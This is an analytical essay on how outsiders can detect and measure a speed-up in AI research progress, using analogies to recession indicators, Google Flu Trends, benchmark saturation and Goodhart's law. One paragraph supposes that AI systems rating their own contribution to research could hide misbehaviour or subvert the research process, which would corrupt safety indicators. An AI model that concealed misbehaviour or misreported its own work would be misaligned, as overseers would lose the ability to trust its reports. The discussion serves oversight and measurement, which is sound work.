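| Signal | First sign of a change | Visible to outsiders | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | During 2025 | Mid-2026 | Early, but greatly exaggerated |
| Staff surveys | April 2026 | April 2026 | Flat until February, then rose sharply after a change of method |
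| Research tests | None | November 2025 onwards | Already close to their top scores |
| Anthropic's capability index | April 2026 | April 2026 | Right direction, uncertain size |
| Mythos on the public index | None | April 2026 | Gave false reassurance |
| Revenue | Early 2026 | May 2026 | Sped up, then slowed by July |
| AI-led share of research | Between February and August 2026 | September 2026 | Large rise, but compatible with a steady pace |

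Code output was the first indicator to rise. According to Anthropic, output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster still in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. But outsiders saw the eightfold increase only in mid-2026, after Mythos had already caused alarm. Like the sewage samples in New Haven, the figures provided an early signal mainly in hindsight. Even if Anthropic had published them promptly, an analyst would have struggled to tell how much of the extra code was useful.

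The staff surveys were misleading in both directions. Median uplift was 2x in both November and February, although the pace had probably changed by February, and the mean fell from over 3x to 2.5x. The reported figure then jumped to 4x for Mythos, and informal estimates had reached about 12x by November 2026. No fixed conversion would turn these figures into the roughly doubled pace on the capability index.

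Converting the Mythos score to the public index caused the most consequential error. The comparison was informative about the industry, where Anthropic was still catching up, but readers used it to judge whether research at Anthropic had accelerated. A separate trend line for each developer would have been more useful.

The capability index was the best single indicator once it included several models after Mythos. Including the internal models made a one-off jump a much less convincing explanation, but it did not give outsiders much earlier warning. dprkay notes that two of them scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. More frequent scores would probably have helped more than access to slightly stronger models.

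METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, about thirteen months after the change. The NBER took almost as long (twelve months) to announce the recession that began in December 2007, but its finding was far more certain. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost 25 months' worth of progress in those thirteen months.

METR's investigation took eleven weeks, and writing up the results took another week. The other ten months or so of the delay passed before its staff arrived at Anthropic. Some of that time was unavoidable, because there were too few models to establish a new slope. But by 14 August Anthropic had a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of its risk report. Publishing that estimate with its uncertainty would have given the public nearly the same warning twelve weeks earlier.

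## Where the comparison with recessions and epidemics fails

Prompt publication would have given readers the warning sooner, but they would still have had little basis for judging how far to trust it. Analysts have measured only two changes in the pace of AI progress, one in 2024 and the later one at Anthropic, and they dispute the size and cause of both. Economists can test a recession indicator on the twelve American recessions since 1948, yet recession indicators still gave false alarms from 2022 to 2024.

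### Two cases instead of twelve

Suppose an indicator gave a warning before both AI accelerations. If its true hit rate, the share of real changes it catches, is p, the chance of catching both is p². That chance is 2.5% when p is 0.16, so the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 16%, which would mean missing about five changes in six, to 100%.

| Record so far | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
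|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

An indicator would need 17 hits in a row to establish a hit rate above 80%. The calculation assumes that every case comes from the same process, which is doubtful because reasoning models probably caused the first acceleration and AI assistance may have caused much of the second.

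Searching past data for good indicators makes the problem worse. If ten worthless indicators each have a 50% chance of seeming to predict any one change, the chance that at least one seems to predict two changes out of two is 94%. The chance that at least one seems to predict twelve out of twelve is only about 0.2%. Analysts also know little about how often an indicator gives false alarms. One that averages a false alarm a year still has a 5% chance of giving none in three years.

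Simulation can supply as many cases as an analyst wants. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their detector raised false alarms 38% of the time, a rate they could not have estimated from two real cases. But whoever writes the simulation also chooses the noise and the shape of the acceleration, so a detector can pass every simulated test and still fail on a kind of change the simulation left out.

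Analysts could test a detector on real data from older technologies. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001. The cost halved about every 20 months until late 2007. Laboratories then switched to a new kind of machine, and within a year the cost fell from about $7 million to about $340,000. An analyst could feed these figures to a detector one quarter at a time, measure how soon it detected the change, and check whether it also detected the slowdown after 2011. Data on chess programs and solar panels could provide further tests. These tests would show whether a detector can find a steeper slope, but not whether it can detect a feedback loop, because none of these technologies does research on itself.

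### Google Flu Trends

An indicator with a good record can also stop working. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*. They compared 50 million common search queries with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. They kept the 45 queries that matched best and fitted

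logit(share of visits) = α + β × logit(share of searches), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

In weeks the team had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. They were available within about a day, while the CDC took one to two weeks.

With 50 million candidates, some queries were bound to match the flu data by chance. The team had to discard searches about high-school basketball, for example, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The model then underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised it that autumn, but it later began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were more than twice the CDC's figure.

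News coverage of a bad flu season probably led healthy people to search for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues also blamed changes to the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes could increase the number of flu searches even if the number of flu cases stayed the same.

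An overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next, so older CDC data could be used to correct the errors. Google's flu estimates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from weeks-old CDC figures and 0.23 for a combination of the two. A later model called ARGO was refitted every week on the latest two years of data, so a search term received less weight once its link with flu weakened. Google stopped publishing its own estimates in 2015.

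The repair worked because the CDC kept producing a slower measure that people trusted. AI has no such measure, but a thorough outside assessment could serve as one if evaluators repeated it regularly. Suppose a quick index shows a speed multiple of 2.6 and an assessment of the same period gives 2.0. The index's publishers could divide later readings by 1.3 until the next assessment. This would correct a steady bias but not one that changes faster than the assessments come out.

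### Benchmarks near their ceiling

AI benchmarks decay in a more predictable way, because models get better at them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows this life cycle in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects, where scores levelled off near the top. The formula behind the ECI shows why a nearly full score is uninformative. If a test has n independent questions with slope a, and a model answers a share P of them correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability is about

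1 / (a × √(nP(1 − P))).

The table applies this to a test of 100 questions of equal difficulty with a slope of 0.21.

| Score on the test | Error in estimated ability (index points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.8 |

As models improve and their scores rise from 50% to 99%, the error grows fivefold. If there were no other noise, detecting an acceleration would then take nearly three times as long, according to the delay formula for a change of slope.

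METR's time-horizon test has already run short of sufficiently hard tasks twice. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) noted that frontier models could already complete many of the original tasks, and models soon nearly exhausted the expanded set. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, but the shortage of harder tasks leaves a wide 95% interval, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra doesn't take the central figure literally, partly because METR had to guess how long people would need for many of the longest tasks.

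Harder tests take time and money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing them. Models might master the new tasks before the set is finished. The essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

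METR added much longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizons double every 3.6 months. The new tasks are long enough to measure some further progress, but at that rate a one-week horizon becomes a one-month horizon in about seven or eight months.

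These problems seem to affect growth rates less than individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time, but the reanalysis could not test for this bias.

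The scale can also distort a growth rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model series improving at a steady pace would therefore appear to accelerate as it passed through this flat region. This is an example of Lewis's objection that a small change in score can hide a large change in capability, or the reverse. The best models' time horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes, where the relationship between length and difficulty is closer to a straight line, so the flat region cannot explain the latest doubling times.

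Training aimed at the tests is harder to rule out. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the recent trend may partly reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, because companies concentrate their efforts on coding. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons at an 80% success rate with the length of tasks that AI completes inside two companies. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not distort a speed multiple, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks overstate the acceleration in real work. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores and the internal figures depend on what staff choose to delegate.

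One of the essay's readers suggested testing AI on problems that nobody has solved yet, because developers can't train on answers that don't exist. Once a problem is solved, it can't be used to test later models, because its solution may enter their training data. But evaluators could give each new batch of problems to the last three models at once. That would measure the progress from one model to the next without requiring a test that stays usable for years.

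### When the observed parties know they are watched

Companies respond to being measured, unlike a virus in a city that tests its sewage, and AI developers have more influence over the result than most companies. The monthly survey behind the American payroll figures covers about 120,000 employers, so no single employer can move the total much. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and each supplies most of the data about itself. They also have reasons to influence the result, because they want to impress investors and avoid restrictions.

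Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The Bank had begun to penalise commercial banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, because deposits had been a good guide to the amount of credit in the economy. Banks responded by arranging loans in forms that the official measure left out, so growth in the measure slowed while credit kept growing. When the government dropped the penalty in 1980, much of the lending returned to the banks' books and the measure jumped.

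Goodhart's law applies readily to AI indicators. If a company tied bonuses to the AI-led share of research, its staff would have reason to give agents many small tasks they would previously have skipped. The share would rise, but research would hardly speed up. Similarly, a company could avoid the letter "Z" to get around a limit on pretraining loss.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) argues more broadly that people base their decisions on the policies they expect, so a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, even if nobody is trying to manipulate a statistic. Suppose analysts have learned how public capability scores relate to internal ones while releases had no legal consequences. A new law then requires an audit of any developer whose best public score rises by more than 10 points in six months. A developer with a model 14 points better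 than its last could release a version with half the gain now and the full model seven months later. It would have reported every score truthfully, but the old relationship between public and internal scores would no longer hold.

AI systems may also affect the measurements. Claude models already rate how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. Chan and colleagues note that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, it could be hard to tell whether safety is improving, and they propose counting incidents in which AI subverts the research process. An indicator that relies on a model's account of its own work would be unreliable if the model were hiding misbehaviour.

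### Confidential reports, auditors and cross-checks

One remedy is the legal confidentiality used in official statistics. Companies tell statistical agencies about their sales and wages partly because the law protects their answers. In the United States, agencies that collect data under a pledge of statistical confidentiality generally can't pass a company's answers to regulators for enforcement, so the company has less to gain from distorting them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on AI research, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with how companies divide their compute, the capital share of their research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents of subversion.

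A published total doesn't conceal individual companies' figures if very few companies contribute to it. Suppose three developers use 60, 35 and 5 units of research compute, and the agency publishes the total of 100. The second company can subtract its own 35 and conclude that its main rival uses at most 65, which is within 9% of the true figure. Under a common rule, the agency would withhold the total if the combined compute of all companies except the two largest was less than 10% of the largest company's compute. Here the combined figure is 5 and the threshold is 6, so the agency would withhold the total.

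The agency could publish an average speed multiple instead, but if one developer doubled its pace and two others didn't change, the average would be only 1.33. Legal protection lets companies answer honestly because their answers can't be used against them, but it also means those answers can't trigger a pause at one company. Confidential statistics are therefore better suited to a general warning than to an alarm with consequences for a particular developer.

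Auditors can provide the company-level evidence by drawing their own samples, interviewing staff and comparing reports with the underlying records. METR's work at Anthropic showed that this is possible, but Anthropic could redact the findings before METR published them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that any such system depends on public trust in the auditors. Trust would be easier to earn if the law guaranteed the auditors' access and a government or an industry-wide levy paid them, so that they could not lose their next visit over a critical finding.

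Auditors can also compare figures that are hard to falsify together. A company that wanted to hide a surge in automated research could record its agents' compute as compute used to serve customers, but its reported revenue per unit of customer compute would then fall. To hide this, it would also have to misstate its revenue or its chip purchases, which appear in the records of its customers, suppliers and tax authorities. Comparing benchmarks doesn't provide the same check, because a company that trains heavily on code raises its scores on many of them at once.

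### Progress faster than the measurements

Epidemics can grow quickly, but their speed has a fairly stable basis. The original strain of Covid-19 had a generation time of about five days. With a reproduction number of R, cases double in roughly

generation time × ln 2 / ln R.

This gives a doubling time of 3.2 days when R is 3 and 1.9 days when R is 6. Daily data can still track the outbreak even if R doubles. New variants can shorten the generation time, but the generation time does not get shorter each time the number of cases doubles.

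AI progress might do that. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. On that estimate, Anthropic's researchers did about 110 weeks' worth of work during METR's eleven-week visit. Progress was only about twice as fast, because labour is one of several inputs. But Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

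Compounding would make an assessment that takes seven months fall further behind with each generation of models. Suppose the first generation takes four months to develop, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. An assessment begun when the second generation was finished would come out after developers had finished the fifth. An assessment begun when the fourth was finished would come out after the twelfth.

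Those numbers cannot hold for long, because training runs and experiments take time no matter how capable the researchers are. If every generation took at least two months, an assessment of the fourth generation would appear after the seventh, and later assessments would be at most about three or four generations behind. Whether measurement can keep up therefore depends heavily on the shortest possible development time, which nobody knows. Davidson thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some new algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs. But he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. At three times the old pace, AI would make 21 months' worth of progress during a seven-month assessment.

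Evaluators could assess a developer each time its best internal score rises by 4 points, instead of on fixed dates. They would then assess it about every three months if the score rises 15 points a year, and about every seven weeks if it rises 30. They would need permanent access and prepared data feeds, since an investigation that starts from nothing can't finish in seven weeks.

AI could help evaluators work faster too, but so far it helps developers more. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI continues to speed up coding more than judgement, evaluators will fall further behind developers.

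### The same data, different conclusions

Epidemiologists broadly agree on how infections spread, so once an outbreak is confirmed they can usually agree on what the next few weeks might look like. AI researchers have no such shared model. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. It describes four of these pictures, and the last column of the table gives observations that would favour each one.

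| Model | What happens as AI takes over research | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | Each improvement in AI speeds up the next | The pace keeps rising while research compute grows at its old rate |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | Automation spreads, but further improvements become too hard to find | The AI-led share keeps rising while the pace levels off or falls |
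| Amdahl's law | A few tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | Staff spend nearly all their time on the same few tasks, and the pace levels off |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new work that only people can do | New kinds of human work keep appearing, even if the pace is high |

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see a feedback loop, while those who expect slow progress reply that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Both readings are reasonable, because progress looks the same whether there is no bottleneck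 or research has not reached it yet.

A doubling of the pace is likely enough under several of these models that observing one wouldn't show which model is right. Suppose one analyst gives the explosion model a probability of 50% and another gives it 5%. If a doubling is 1.5 times as likely under that model as under the alternatives, observing one raises their probabilities to 60% and about 7%. The analysts could agree completely about the measurement and still disagree about what comes next. An observation ten times as likely under the explosion model as under the alternatives would instead raise their probabilities to 91% and 34%.

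The doubling does rule out a very low ceiling on how much AI can speed up research. Under Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up a share s of the work, the whole can never go more than 1/s times as fast. If AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, as METR's central estimates imply, s can't be more than about 59%. But a share of 20% would still limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

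Tests of harder research skills could better distinguish between the models. Toner and colleagues rank these skills from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of research. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, since results from the top may arrive only shortly before full automation. METR's evaluation-design task is an early test of work near the top, and AI systems' failure on it favours the Amdahl and expanding-pie models for now. That evidence will lose its force if AI systems start to pass such tests within a few months.

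Records of how researchers spend their time would also help. The expanding-pie model would gain support if staff at an AI company moved from coding to checking results and then to a kind of work that had not existed before, and would lose support if the list of human tasks only got shorter. According to the report, employment data might come too late, because a company could sideline its researchers before it changed its hiring.

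Forecasters have identified in advance one observation that would bring their estimates closer together. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the figures were 20.5% and 18%. Success on an existing benchmark of day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected models to master it by 2027. The exact figures are uncertain because few people took part.

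The two groups still disagreed widely about what an acceleration would do to society. The superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, below 0.5%, while the experts' median was above 18% for each. They remained far apart even when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. CSET's participants disagreed similarly about whether AI that excels at AI research would quickly become good at other things. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If it rose as companies automated more of their research, the effects could spread quickly to other industries. If it stayed low, AI would have to learn each new field through slow and expensive data collection, and governments would have more time to respond.
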